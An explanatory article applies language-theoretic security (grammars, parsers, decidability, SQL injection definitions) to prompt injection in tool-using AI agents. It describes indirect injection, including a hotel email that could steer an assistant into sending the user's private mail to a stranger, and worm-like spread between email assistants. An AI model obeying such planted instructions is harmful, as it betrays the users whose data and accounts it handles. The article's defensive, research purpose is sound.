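# Language-theoretic security and prompt injection in tool-using AI agents

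## Tool calls, prompt injection and formal languages

Proponents of language-theoretic security, or LangSec, trace many computer break-ins to a gap between the inputs a program accepts and the inputs its programmer expected. Their remedy, as Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith describe it in *Seventy Years of Parsing*, is to treat input handling as a problem in formal language theory and build a parser (the part of a program that works out the structure of incoming data) that accepts exactly what the programmer expected. Much of the early work dealt with file formats and network protocols, where an input is a string of bytes and somebody could, in principle, write down which strings are valid.

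An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, which continues whatever text it receives. Ordinary software acts on some of the model's output, for example by sending an email or changing a database. The agent receives its orders as text, in the same stream as the web pages, documents and messages it works on. Outsiders who get their words into that stream can sometimes steer what the agent does, which is called prompt injection. Whether the LangSec argument applies to prompt injection depends on how an agent reads and acts, and on what computer scientists mean by a language.

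### One turn of an agent

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read a hotel's email and put the check-in date in the calendar. The developer has given the assistant three tools, which are functions in ordinary code that the model can request by name. `read_email` fetches a message from the user's inbox, `add_event(date, title)` adds an event to the calendar, and `send_email(to, body)` sends a message from the user's account. This task doesn't require sending email, but the assistant has `send_email` because it also answers the user's email on other days. These tools are ordinary. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes a `send_email` function with the same two arguments, and Anthropic's beginner tutorial *Build a tool-using agent* uses a calendar tool. The hotel's email is untrusted because anyone who knows the user's address can write to that inbox and sign as the hotel.

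Software first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next output. The context opens with the developer's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt. It also includes a description of each tool, with a name, a sentence or two on when to use the tool, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the fields a call may have and their types. These descriptions are text like the rest of the context. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, in a syntax the model was trained on, and bills the developer for their length. The user's request comes last.

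The model then predicts a token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text, and predicts the next. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, stresses that nothing else happens inside the model. Because of its training, the model is likely to continue a request like this one with a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The model cannot execute the call. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it emits a structured request, and either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation.

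So the first call asks for `read_email`. The application fetches the message, appends it to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model, which now has the hotel's words in its context. If all goes well, the next call looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "add_event",
  "arguments": {
    "date": "2027-03-14",
    "title": "Check-in, Hotel Aurora"
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a common text format for structured data, with braces around an object and quotation marks around names and strings. Vendors wrap calls a little differently, but applications handle them in much the same way. The application parses the text, looks up the function `add_event`, and runs it with those two arguments. The calendar's reply goes into the context, and the model writes a sentence telling the user that the entry is there. The loop stops because that sentence contains no further call.

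Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, divide the loop into six steps. Two are optional, namely searching a document database before the model answers and writing out reasoning before the tool call. Developers can't observe some loops as they run. For example, Anthropic runs web search on its own servers, and one request can trigger several searches whose results the model reads before the developer's code receives anything.

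Tool calls were already routine in 2025. For *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, Von Hippel and Miyazono asked Maitai, which hosts language models and routes requests to them, to analyze its customers' traffic. About 32.7% of requests involved tool calls, and 21.2% involved structured output, where the model's answer has to fit a schema even though no tool runs. There was little overlap between the two groups. These figures come from one company, so they may not hold elsewhere.

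### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is untrusted text in the context that makes a model act against the wishes of the people it works for. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, as when a member of the public gets a company's chatbot to ignore the company's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text in a web page, document or email that the model will read while working for somebody else. In the hotel example, an email containing an injection could make the assistant send the user's private correspondence to a stranger.

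At least two parties found the flaw in 2022. The security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on May 3, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), and published the report on September 22. Preamble first called the problem "command injection", according to its *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class*. On September 11, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was given a passage to translate and instead followed an instruction inside it. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), and that name had stuck by the time Preamble published its report.

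He chose the word "injection" because developers were building products on GPT-3 the way web programmers had once built database commands, by joining their own instructions to whatever the user typed. In the older attack, called SQL injection, attackers typed pieces of SQL, the database language, into web forms, and the database ran them. On September 15 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and strangers soon used prompt injection to make it post absurdities and a threat.

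In those cases the attacker was also the person talking to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which somebody else plants text where an application will retrieve it. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they built with GPT-4. They were particularly worried about email assistants, which can pick up an injection by reading mail and pass it on by sending mail, so it could spread from inbox to inbox like a computer worm.

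Researchers have since moved in that direction. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 17 cover direct injection and 20 cover indirect injection. In 30 of the 37, the attacker aims to corrupt what the system does, for instance by hijacking its task or actions; in four, the attacker aims to steal data. Wang and colleagues also rank the contents of the context by trust. They treat system and user prompts as trusted, but not tool results, because the agent does not control the environment those results come from. Material from document databases and training sets falls somewhere in between, and an attack through it is called supply-chain injection. Material of every rank ends up in one context, with textual separators between the parts.

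Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. He quoted a Twitter reply from an engineer who posts as glyph. Older flaws such as SQL injection are syntax errors, glyph argued, and programmers can fix them by correcting the syntax, whereas "There's no formal syntax for AI like this". This passing remark is a testable claim about formal languages.

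### Languages, grammars and recognizers

In formal language theory, an alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of strings. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, warn that these familiar words mislead, because a language in this sense does not include meanings. A program's input language is the set of inputs that the program should accept.

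A small language can be a list. For a large or infinite one somebody has to write a grammar, a finite set of rules that generates exactly the strings of the language. Here is one for calendar dates:

```
date  → year "-" month "-" day
year  → digit digit digit digit
month → "01" | "02" | ... | "12"
day   → "01" | "02" | ... | "31"
digit → "0" | "1" | ... | "9"
```

The vertical bar means "or". These five rules generate 3,720,000 strings, including `2027-03-14`, the date in the call above, but not `March 14`. They also allow February 31, which a longer grammar could exclude. But if the hotel expects its guest on the 14th, `2027-03-15` is a mistake that no grammar of dates could detect, because the string is a valid date and the mistake is in what it means.

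A recognizer, as the term is used here, is a program that always finishes with an answer about whether a string belongs to a language, as a security check must. Theorists often use the word more loosely. Lucas and colleagues, for example, allow a recognizer to run forever on a string outside the language, and call a program that always answers a decider. A parser also recovers the string's structure, such as which digits are the month, but it still has to recognize the language because it must reject strings outside it.

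Languages differ in how much memory a recognizer needs. For dates, a finite-state machine will do: it reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Balanced brackets need more. The language contains `()` and `(())()` but not `(()` or `)(`, and one rule generates it:

```
S → "(" S ")" S | nothing
```

No finite-state machine recognizes this language. Suppose a machine has *k* states. There are *k* + 1 runs of opening brackets with lengths from 0 to *k*, so two of them, of different lengths *i* and *j*, must leave the machine in the same state. If *i* closing brackets are then added to each, only the first string balances, but the machine has no memory apart from its state and must accept both or reject both. Adding a stack, a memory that gives back only the item most recently put on it, solves the problem. The machine puts an item on the stack for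 every opening bracket and removes one for every closing bracket. If the designer caps the depth of nesting, a finite-state machine is enough.

The linguist Noam Chomsky set out a ranking of this kind, now called the Chomsky hierarchy, in the 1950s. It has four classes, and the table adds one more, the deterministic context-free languages, because they matter a great deal in practice. Each class in the table contains all the classes above it.

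| Class of language | Machine it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A finite-state machine | Dates such as `2027-03-14` |
| Deterministic context-free | A finite-state machine with one stack, which never guesses | Balanced brackets |
| Context-free | The same machine, allowed to guess | Strings of *a* and *b* that read the same backward |
| Context-sensitive | A Turing machine with a tape in proportion to the input | Some number of *a*'s, then as many *b*'s, then as many *c*'s |
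| Recursively enumerable | A Turing machine with unlimited tape | Computer programs that eventually stop |

A Turing machine can read and write anywhere on its tape, and with unlimited tape it can compute whatever any computer can. A machine with one stack sometimes has to guess. To check that a string reads the same backward, it must store the first half and compare it with the second, but nothing in the string marks the middle. The machine has to guess where the middle is, and the string counts as valid if at least one guess makes the halves match.

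A further benefit of avoiding guessing is that every deterministic context-free language has a grammar that gives each valid string exactly one parse. Writing such a grammar takes some care. The bracket rule above has this property, but a grammar that builds longer strings by joining any two balanced strings generates the same language and can group `()()()` in two ways. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, a founding LangSec article from 2011, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues match the never-guessing machine with unambiguous grammars in general. This is slightly too broad, because the language of palindromes has an unambiguous grammar but still requires guessing.

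The formats at the bottom of the table can express problems that no program can solve in every case, such as whether a given program eventually stops. Lucas and colleagues point out that nobody can build a parser for such a format that always decides correctly whether an input is valid, so the designer has to compromise or change the format.

JSON is above the regular languages in the Chomsky hierarchy. Its objects can contain objects to any depth, so a recognizer needs a stack, but it never has to guess. Sassaman and colleagues recommended JSON as arguably the closest thing to what they wanted for exchanging complex data. Calls to `add_event` alone, with two string fields and no nesting, form a regular language. English is harder to classify. Fitch and Friederici report that most researchers place human languages slightly above the context-free class, but that result concerns the form of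 sentences, not the requests they express.

### Three places where an agent meets a language

The model's input is a string, so one can ask which strings the model should accept. For the hotel errand, that string contains the developer's instructions, three tool descriptions and a sentence from the user. The software that assembles the string follows a fixed layout, but most of the content within that layout is English, for which the developer has no grammar.

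The model's tool call is also a string, but for this string the developer has a schema that defines what is valid, and vendors can make the model follow it as it writes. Von Hippel and Miyazono see the opportunity for LangSec in the model's output. They argue that developers write the parsers for this output piecemeal, and that an attacker might lead a model to produce output that exploits a bug in one. A schema can also be very loose. The `date` field can use the small grammar above, but the `body` of `send_email` has to accept nearly anything a person might want to write.

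The calendar's result could be one of a few fixed strings that a developer could list, but `read_email` returns whatever the sender wrote. OpenAI lets the developer choose the format of results, which may be JSON, an error code or plain text, and the model interprets them as needed. The hotel's email goes into the context that the model uses to predict its next call, whether to `add_event` or to `send_email`.

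## The language-theoretic argument, step by step

Some protocols and file formats go on producing security holes no matter how many holes programmers close. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, put the blame on the formats. They argued that the designers had unwittingly given programmers problems that no program can solve, so that no amount of testing would be enough. Their examples range from database queries to security certificates, but the argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

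1. A program that takes input is a recognizer for some language and also an interpreter of it. It accepts certain strings, and those strings determine what it does.
2. If nobody has specified the language, or if the checking code is too weak to recognize it, inputs that the programmer did not foresee get past the check.
3. Such inputs can put the program into states that nobody designed, and an attacker who chooses them carefully can make the program compute things there.
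4. A program can check every input correctly only if the language is decidable, meaning that a recognizer for it exists. A general method for checking that two parsers agree exists only for simpler languages still.

In their view, designers should therefore choose the weakest language sufficient for the task, and a program should recognize an entire input before acting on any of it.

### Input as a program

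The organizers of the annual LangSec Workshop (2026) state premise 1 in its strongest form. They argue that software that processes input is an interpreter and the input is its program, so checking input is essentially the same job as verifying a program. The assistant's `add_event` function fits this description because its programs are pairs of a date and a title, and each pair makes the calendar do something different.

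In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), Bratus, who helped found the LangSec movement, explains why this makes parsers unusually hard to build. A bridge engineer knows roughly how much wind the bridge must bear, but a parser must withstand every possible input, and nobody can search or simulate them all. Its safety depends on whether the programmer can predict its behavior, which Bratus thinks is feasible only for fairly simple machines.

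Much software contains nothing that looks like a parser. An operating system's internal interfaces, for example, receive calls, flags and memory buffers in some order, and often no document describes a language of such sequences. Palmer, Rogers and Adams address this case in a paper listed in the LangSec Workshop's *Abstracts* (2026). They trace each object through its lifetime, infer from the traces which sequences of operations the interface accepts in practice, and look for departures from what it should accept. The premise that every program with an input has an input language still holds here, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone could write that language's grammar.

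### A check that is too weak

Consider a website whose visitors quote one another in comments, with `<q>` before each quotation and `</q>` after it. Quotations may contain quotations, to any depth. One rule generates the valid comments:

```
comment → character comment
        | "<q>" comment "</q>" comment
        | nothing
```

Here `character` stands for any character except the two angle brackets. This is the language of balanced brackets with ordinary text mixed in, so a recognizer needs a stack. Suppose the programmer checks comments with a regular expression instead. In its textbook form, a regular expression is a pattern that describes a regular language, and a finite-state machine can do the matching. A first attempt might be:

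```
([^<>]|<q>|</q>)*
```

The pattern allows any number of items, each of which is an ordinary character, an opening tag or a closing tag. It accepts every valid comment. It also accepts `a</q>b<q>`, where the tags are the wrong way round, because nothing in it keeps count. The programmer might tighten it:

```
([^<>]|<q>[^<>]*</q>)*
```

The pattern now rejects stray tags, but it also rejects `<q>a<q>b</q></q>`, a valid comment with one quotation inside another. Longer patterns can handle two or three levels of nesting, but no regular expression can handle every depth, for the same reason that no finite-state machine can recognize all balanced brackets. Any regular expression will therefore reject some valid comments or accept some invalid ones.

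If a site wraps each comment in its own tags, an extra closing tag that the loose pattern accepts can end the site's element early, and the browser then treats the rest of the comment as part of the surrounding page. The workshop's organizers attribute much of cross-site scripting, in which attackers get their own code to run in other people's browsers, to regular expressions that "validate" HTML. The loose pattern is still tempting because users complain when a site rejects their comments.

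To handle this soundly, the site can either use a parser with a stack or cap the depth of quotations and write a pattern that is exact up to the cap. Capping works well with one kind of tag but badly with many. In Lucas and colleagues' construction for capped nesting, the machine has one state for every possible sequence of unclosed tags. With ten kinds of tag and five levels, that comes to 111,111 states, plus one for rejection.

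Researchers have made the same mistake in security tools. Several tools for screening database queries modeled the permitted queries as a regular language. One tool's designers wrote that they had not encountered in practice the nested constructions that would make this model inexact. Sassaman and colleagues found four such constructions in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, argues that telling programmers to take more care gives them nothing definite to do and gives auditors nothing definite to look for. It cites a flaw in how the web server Nginx read the length of a piece of a message. Programmers thoroughly understood a very similar flaw in the Apache server in 2002, but nobody found the one in Nginx until about ten years later. Nginx's parser was a tangled, hand-written finite-state machine with 57 branching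 statements and 272 single-character cases, and careful people read it without seeing the problem.

### Weird machines

Programmers write the code that runs after an input check assuming that the check worked. Suppose a message states the length of its own contents. A programmer who believes that earlier code compared the stated length with the real one will write later code that copies that many bytes without checking again. If the belief is false, a message with the wrong length puts the program in a state its designers never considered, but its instructions keep running and changing that state. An attacker can choose inputs that chain several such steps together. Momot and colleagues describe an exploit as a program written in crafted inputs, with fragments of the victim's own code as its instructions. The unintended computation these inputs cause is called a weird machine.

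The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 involved this kind of false length. When a request was shorter than its stated length, OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, filled the gap in its reply with whatever came next in its memory.

Some formats give attackers more computing power than others. TrueType fonts contain small programs that adjust the shapes of letters, written in a language that can express any computation. In an attack that Julia Wolf analyzed in 2013, the attacker first exploited a memory error and then used the font's own program to carry out the rest, including changing the operating system's kernel memory. Sassaman and colleagues therefore treat computing power as a privilege. On this view, a format should give its inputs only the power they need, just as security engineers try to give each program only the access it needs.

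Many weird machines depend on corrupted memory, so premise 3 might lose its force if all programmers moved to newer languages such as Java and Rust, which make memory hard to corrupt. When Farrow raised this, Bratus replied that programs would still receive unexpected input, store it safely and then act on it. He argued that web applications in memory-safe languages are notoriously easy to attack, and that memory safety can even help attackers, because they no longer have to worry about crashing the system with a clumsy input.

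That is a good reply, but it stretches the idea of a weird machine. Corrupted memory is plainly a state that nobody intended, whereas an intact program's command is wrong only if somebody has already specified which commands are wrong. Bratus accepts this and says that programmers can rule out illegal states only after working out which inputs and outputs are legal.

### What an algorithm can decide

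The problems of checking an input and checking whether two parsers agree become undecidable at different points in the Chomsky hierarchy. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

| Class of language | Is this string valid? | Do two grammars generate the same language? | Does one grammar generate only strings that the other generates too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
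| Deterministic context-free | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Context-free | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Context-sensitive | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Recursively enumerable | Undecidable in general | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The words "in general" belong in the bottom row because that class also contains the classes above it, whose languages are all decidable.

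Checking whether two parsers agree becomes undecidable for much simpler languages. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they generate the same language. Géraud Sénizergues proved that such an algorithm does exist for deterministic pushdown automata, which are machines with one stack and at most one possible move at each step. This result is the main reason Momot and colleagues tell designers to stay within the deterministic context-free languages.

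Agreement matters because a system usually contains several parsers for the same messages. When two components read the same bytes as different messages, LangSec researchers call it a parser differential. Researchers found more than 20 of these in the software that handles the web's security certificates. In some cases, an attack could work without crashing any software: a certificate authority read one name in a request and signed the certificate, and a browser then read a different, more valuable name in it.

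The decidability result guarantees less than it seems to. A filter that protects an older program should let through only strings that the program can handle. Whether it does so is the question in the table's last column, which is undecidable even for deterministic context-free languages. Two parsers can also accept the same strings but give them different structures. Lucas and colleagues point out that for context-free grammars, it is decidable whether two grammars always produce the same parse trees but undecidable whether they generate the same language, even though the first condition is stricter.

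Real parsers are programs rather than grammars. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any nontrivial question about what arbitrary programs compute, and Momot and colleagues concede that developers could hardly use Sénizergues's method on their own code. They recommend generating parsers from a grammar, so that only the few people who write the generators have to do the proofs. In *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI*, a talk at the 2025 workshop, the speakers extended this approach by using AI and automated testing to draft a format's specification from old code and documentation. A tool called EverParse then generated a formally verified parser from that specification.

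Sassaman and colleagues also overstate the case when they say that no "80/20" approximation to an undecidable problem is possible. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every pair of parsers. An engineer may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree, or find out by testing that they don't. Testing is hard too, partly because someone must first separate the parser from the code around it, as Ali and Smith observe in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*. But it can succeed. At the 2026 LangSec Workshop, Applegate and Kellas described a tool that generates test files for the three programs that come with Python for reading its "pickle" format, often used to store machine-learning models. The tool found 14 disagreements among the programs, four of them serious enough to let a malicious file past security scanners.

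The recommended class also excludes many common formats. Of the eleven that Lucas and colleagues classify, only JSON and web addresses are context-free. The usual obstacle is a length field, because a context-free grammar cannot make a number in one place control the size of what follows. Momot and colleagues had said that Google's Protocol Buffers can stay within the class, but Lucas and colleagues put it outside. A recognizer still exists for nearly all of these formats. PDF is the doubtful case because it can contain JavaScript, and validity is undecidable if a valid file's script must run without error. For old formats of this kind, the workshop's organizers propose filtering inputs down to a safe subset.

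### Seven errors and the case against tolerance

Momot and colleagues sorted the ways in which programmers and designers depart from the conclusion into seven errors:

| Error | What goes wrong | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing | Checks lie scattered through the code that acts on the input | The web framework Rails left the operating system to judge file paths |
| Non-minimalist input handling | The parser has more power than the language needs | The search engine Elasticsearch accepted queries in a general-purpose programming language |
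| Language beyond deterministic context-free | People and tools cannot reason reliably about the parser | An image could move the point at which Adobe Reader wrote pixels, and Reader did not check the bounds |
| Differing interpretations | Two components read one message differently | Android's signature checker and its installer saw different contents in one package |
| Incomplete specification | The standard leaves open what is valid | An early encryption standard barely covered when part of a key may travel unencrypted |
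| Overloaded field | One field does two jobs | In a protocol for setting clocks, a field for choosing a key could also mean that no authentication was required |
| Permissive processing | The program acts on invalid input | Heartbleed |

Jon Postel recommended permissive processing in his specification of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, advising programmers to "be liberal in what you accept from others". The advice helped machines from different makers communicate, and engineers came to treat it as a general principle. Sassaman and colleagues object that it improves compatibility but makes behavior less consistent. If two programs each try to infer the intended meaning of a malformed message, they may interpret it differently, which creates a parser differential.

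Repairing bad input also makes attacks hard to spot. PDF and Flash readers routinely corrected faulty files, so security scanners could not tell harmless defects from malicious ones, and attackers learned to use the correction itself in their exploits. Momot and colleagues want programs to accept only precisely defined input. If a program has to support a faulty client, its developers should write the client's variant into the specification, where reviewers can see it.

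Momot and colleagues want programs to check all input before using it, in two separate steps. The program parses a general format such as JSON and then checks the result against a complete schema, because few programs should accept everything that JSON allows. An old complaint is that checks are too slow, and one programmer noted in 1973 that checking data before every operation could take longer than the useful work. Brady and Smith presented a partial solution at the 2026 workshop. Their method finds where a program changes its data, so that the program re-checks values only after a change.

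### Evidence from OpenSSL and the power grid

To see how much these errors matter, Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that 35 of them, or about 74%, would not have occurred if the library's design had avoided the seven errors. Of those 35, they attributed 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. The remaining 12 of the 47 were outside LangSec's scope, and were mostly errors in cryptography or in the timing of simultaneous operations.

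The estimate comes from LangSec advocates who judged for themselves what a different design would have prevented. None of the 47 vulnerabilities came from a language beyond the deterministic context-free class, so the survey supports recognizing input before acting on it but provides hardly any evidence for choosing a weaker language.

A more direct test examined DNP3, a protocol that US power companies use to monitor and control equipment. Adam Crain and Chris Sistrunk tested more than 20 DNP3 products with a fuzzer, a program that sends malformed inputs to a parser and watches for failures. Only two products showed no faults, and 31 public security advisories followed. Dale Peterson's *DNP3 Master Fuzzing* calls the findings a big deal because the faults reached the control center. An attacker at one unmanned substation could crash the control system of an entire transmission network with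 a packet or two.

Bratus, Crain and colleagues then built a DNP3 parser on LangSec principles, described in *Implementing a vertically hardened DNP3 control stack for power applications*. They collected every rule about message structure, including rules that the standard mentions only in passing while describing how equipment should behave. They turned these rules into a grammar and used a toolkit called Hammer to write code that closely resembles it. This work exposed gaps in the standard, which does not specify, for example, whether a request to select equipment may be empty or may mix different kinds of action. The grammar also forced the programmers to state that a message must have contents. Some commercial products had left out this check and crashed when they received an empty message.

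The same fuzzer found one fault in the new parser, which let an input use up the machine's resources, and the programmers fixed it. A second fuzzer, which monitors the running code and steers toward parts it has not yet reached, caused no crashes in about 16 hours.

The comparison has limits. The programmers had studied the faults in the commercial products before they started, and Crain, who worked on the parser, had also developed the first fuzzer. The parser covered 70 to 80% of the protocol and had not been through years of use. Bratus and colleagues had no source code for the commercial products, so they could not run the second fuzzer on them in the same way. The new parser is also not strict throughout. DNP3 allows times relative to a reference time sent earlier in the message, but some existing equipment leaves out the reference, and the parser accepts such messages to work with that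 equipment. Still, the few commercial products that did well all implemented small, restrictive subsets of DNP3, which is better evidence for choosing a weaker language than the comparison with the new parser.

### Valid messages and authority

A flawless DNP3 parser would still pass a well-formed command from an intruder. Peterson points out that industrial protocols in general are "insecure by design", so attackers often don't need a programming flaw.

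Momot and colleagues accept that a program may need more checks after parsing, such as verifying a signature. They want to keep those checks out of the grammar, which should only ensure that the program can reliably find the signature. The later checks still depend on parsing. Attackers got around Android's signature check because the installer read the package differently from the verifier. Authentication also adds messages to parse, and Bratus and colleagues criticize a proposed authentication scheme for DNP3 partly because it gives attackers more to target. Reliable authorization therefore requires correct parsing, but correct parsing doesn't establish who is allowed to give an order.

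### The claim for AI systems

Von Hippel and Miyazono make the fullest attempt to extend the argument to AI. They hold that the security of systems built on language models is inherently a language-theoretic problem, and they consider three ways to control such systems. Developers can try to give the model the right goals, people can review everything it produces, or software can check that its output has specified properties. They doubt that AI labs will manage the first in time, and they expect AI output to be too voluminous and complex for people to review. That leaves formal checks, which are best suited to structured outputs and tool calls.

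Structured outputs need parsers that assume nothing about what the model has written, because an attacker may have influenced it. These parsers should be safe to run beside the main application, and they should reject bad output with an error clear enough for the model to try again. Tool calls need policies, and Von Hippel and Miyazono give the examples of a database tool that must never delete data and a weather tool that must not run more than 100 queries a second.

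Both policies fit the theory. A restricted grammar for database queries could exclude every command that deletes data. The limit on weather queries applies to a series of calls, so checking each call on its own can't enforce it, but a series of calls is also a string. Sassaman and colleagues had already pointed to work by Fred Schneider, who treated a security policy as an automaton that reads a program's actions one by one and halts the program if an action breaks the policy.

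Maitai's combined traffic figures show that roughly half of all requests to the company were for text that other software would parse. They don't show how often the parsing goes wrong.

Von Hippel and Miyazono also surveyed five founders of AI startups backed by Y Combinator, a San Francisco investor. Four used structured outputs and four had security concerns. None let AI change their live systems on its own. Von Hippel and Miyazono call the results anecdotal, since five people from one investor's private network don't represent the industry. One result fits poorly with their warning about a spread of improvised parsers, since only one of the five founders had written a parser and most relied on established tools.

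They propose three lines of research:

- Type contracts would guarantee that a structured output has the promised fields and types, and could go on to more demanding conditions.
- Formal verification would have AI systems prove that their own output is correct or safe.
- Sandboxing would run tools in isolation when a policy is too hard to enforce, for example by giving the model a temporary copy of a database.

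In 2025, they considered it an open question whether AI could consistently prove nontrivial theorems about software. At the May 2026 workshop, Julien Vanegue of Bloomberg described language models as ubiquitous in generating proofs about programs. LangSec's original complaint applied here too, because the bottleneck, he said, had become the specification, which somebody has to write before there is anything to prove.

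At the same workshop, Hugo O'Connor presented *CBCL* (2026), a language for messages between agents. It builds on von Hippel and Miyazono's analysis and keeps every message within the deterministic context-free languages, even when agents define new vocabulary at runtime. O'Connor's machine-checked proofs show that these definitions cannot expand without limit or overwrite the core vocabulary. One question for a panel at the workshop was whether LangSec can help AI.

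Von Hippel and Miyazono's list of possible exploits exposes a weakness in the argument. Their example for an email tool is a phishing campaign, but phishing emails are well-formed, so a parser would accept them. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, explain that the same action by an agent can be legitimate or a violation, depending on whose instruction led to it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to forward the hotel's booking details to a colleague, and it writes a `send_email` call. On another day, words planted in an incoming message lead it to write exactly the same call. A recognizer that sees only the call has to accept both or reject both, because they are the same string.

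## What makes an input an injection

If the same tool call can be legitimate one day and an attack another, the difference must lie in how the call came about. Database programmers call this kind of fault "injection". *Abstract Code Injection* (Buro and Mastroeni) observes that many researchers have worked on preventing injection, but few on the harder problem of defining it. Two existing definitions are precise enough to test on a prompt.

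### A query and its parse tree

Su and Wassermann (2006), in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, gave the first formal definition. Their example is an online store that keeps its customers' credit card numbers. A customer enters a name and picks a card type, and the store's program joins these to some fixed text to make a database query. For John and card type 2, the query is:

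```sql
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2
```

This asks for the numbers of John's cards of that type. The database parses the query into a tree, and the part after `WHERE` looks roughly like this:

```
AND
├── =
│   ├── uname
│   └── text: John       (from the customer)
└── =
    ├── cardtype
    └── number: 2        (from the customer)
```

Each piece of input fills exactly one node. But an attacker could send a number followed by `OR` and another condition as the card type. SQL groups `AND` more tightly than `OR`, so the number stays in the comparison with `cardtype`, while the added condition becomes a new branch at the top of the tree. No node then contains the whole input and nothing else. If the added condition is always true, the database returns every customer's card numbers. The store's program neutralized quotation marks, which attackers use to break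 out of a piece of text, but this didn't prevent the attack because a number has no quotation marks around it.

The definition needs a grammar for queries, a list of the kinds of parse tree node that input may fill, and a record of which characters came from outside. A query is an injection attack if it parses and at least one piece of input is not exactly the text under a permitted node. Queries that don't parse are excluded because the database wouldn't run them. The programmer chooses which kinds of node to permit. Bugzilla, a program for tracking software bugs, lets people store whole search conditions, so its list would have to include conditions.

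Su and Wassermann built a checker, SQLCHECK, that puts random markers around every input and parses the resulting query with a grammar that allows the markers only around permitted nodes. They tested it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. In each language it stopped all 18,424 attacks and let through all 3,824 legitimate requests, taking about three milliseconds per query. Su and Wassermann acknowledge that nobody had designed those attacks to defeat SQLCHECK.

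This definition assumes that the fixed text of the query expresses what the programmer wanted. If a programmer writes a query that deletes the wrong table, that is a mistake rather than an injection.

### Values and code

Ray and Ligatti (2012), in *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, found that the parse-tree definition misses some attacks and flags some harmless queries. A function call fills a single node, so if the programmer permits expressions of every kind, an attacker can make the database run a function without the query counting as an attack. A harmless program might take a file name and an extension separately and join them with a dot. Neither input fills the resulting text node by itself, so the query counts as an attack.

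Ray and Ligatti proposed looking at what the input does in the query. A closed value is an expression that is already fully evaluated and has no variables left to fill in, such as `2`, `'John'` or `TRUE`. Any symbol that cannot be part of a closed value is code, and an injection occurs when at least one symbol copied from untrusted input ends up as code. The two definitions compare as follows:

| Untrusted input | Su and Wassermann | Ray and Ligatti |
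|---|---|---|
| The number 2 as a card type | No injection | No injection |
| A number, the word `OR` and a further condition | Injection | Injection |
| A function call, where the programmer permits all expressions | No injection | Injection |
| A file name and an extension that the program joins | Injection | No injection |

Ray and Ligatti leave intent out of their definition of an injection because they consider it subjective whether an act is malicious. Some injections are therefore welcome, such as the commands people send to a database through phpMyAdmin, a web tool for managing databases. The definition also excludes some malicious inputs. For example, somebody might get a program to compare a password with `TRUE`, which could cause an error, but `TRUE` is a value and so isn't an injection.

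### Parameterized queries

Ray and Ligatti also proved a result that surprised them. In a simplified version of SQL, if a program always copies some untrusted input unchanged into its query, and the query is valid for at least one input, then some other input will inject code. A parameterized query avoids the copying. The programmer writes the query with placeholders and hands over the inputs separately:

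```sql
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname=? AND cardtype=?
```

Each question mark stands for a value, so the structure of the tree no longer depends on the input. If somebody sends a number, the word `OR` and another condition, the database treats all of it as a single card type instead of parsing it as SQL, and either finds no match or reports an error.

Poll (*LangSec revisited*, 2018) considers this approach better than a checker like SQLCHECK because it prevents unsafe queries instead of trying to catch them while the program runs. The approach works only where the input is supposed to be a value. Su and Wassermann point out that it doesn't help applications that accept query fragments, as Bugzilla does.

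### Processing and forwarding

Heartbleed and the faults in the power-grid products were processing errors, because the program that received the input handled it wrongly. Poll, a computer scientist at Radboud University, distinguishes such errors from forwarding flaws, in which a program passes input to another system that interprets it. In an SQL injection, for example, the database parses the query correctly and executes it as written. The attacker uses an intended feature that was accidentally exposed.

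Poll wrote his paper because nearly all the work at the LangSec workshops concerned parser bugs, and he warned that fixing every parser bug would still leave the forwarding flaws. The workshops still cover these flaws. In 2026, Alata and Gimenez presented JunId, which the LangSec Workshop's abstracts describe as a fast algorithm that uses grammars to help find injection flaws in source code.

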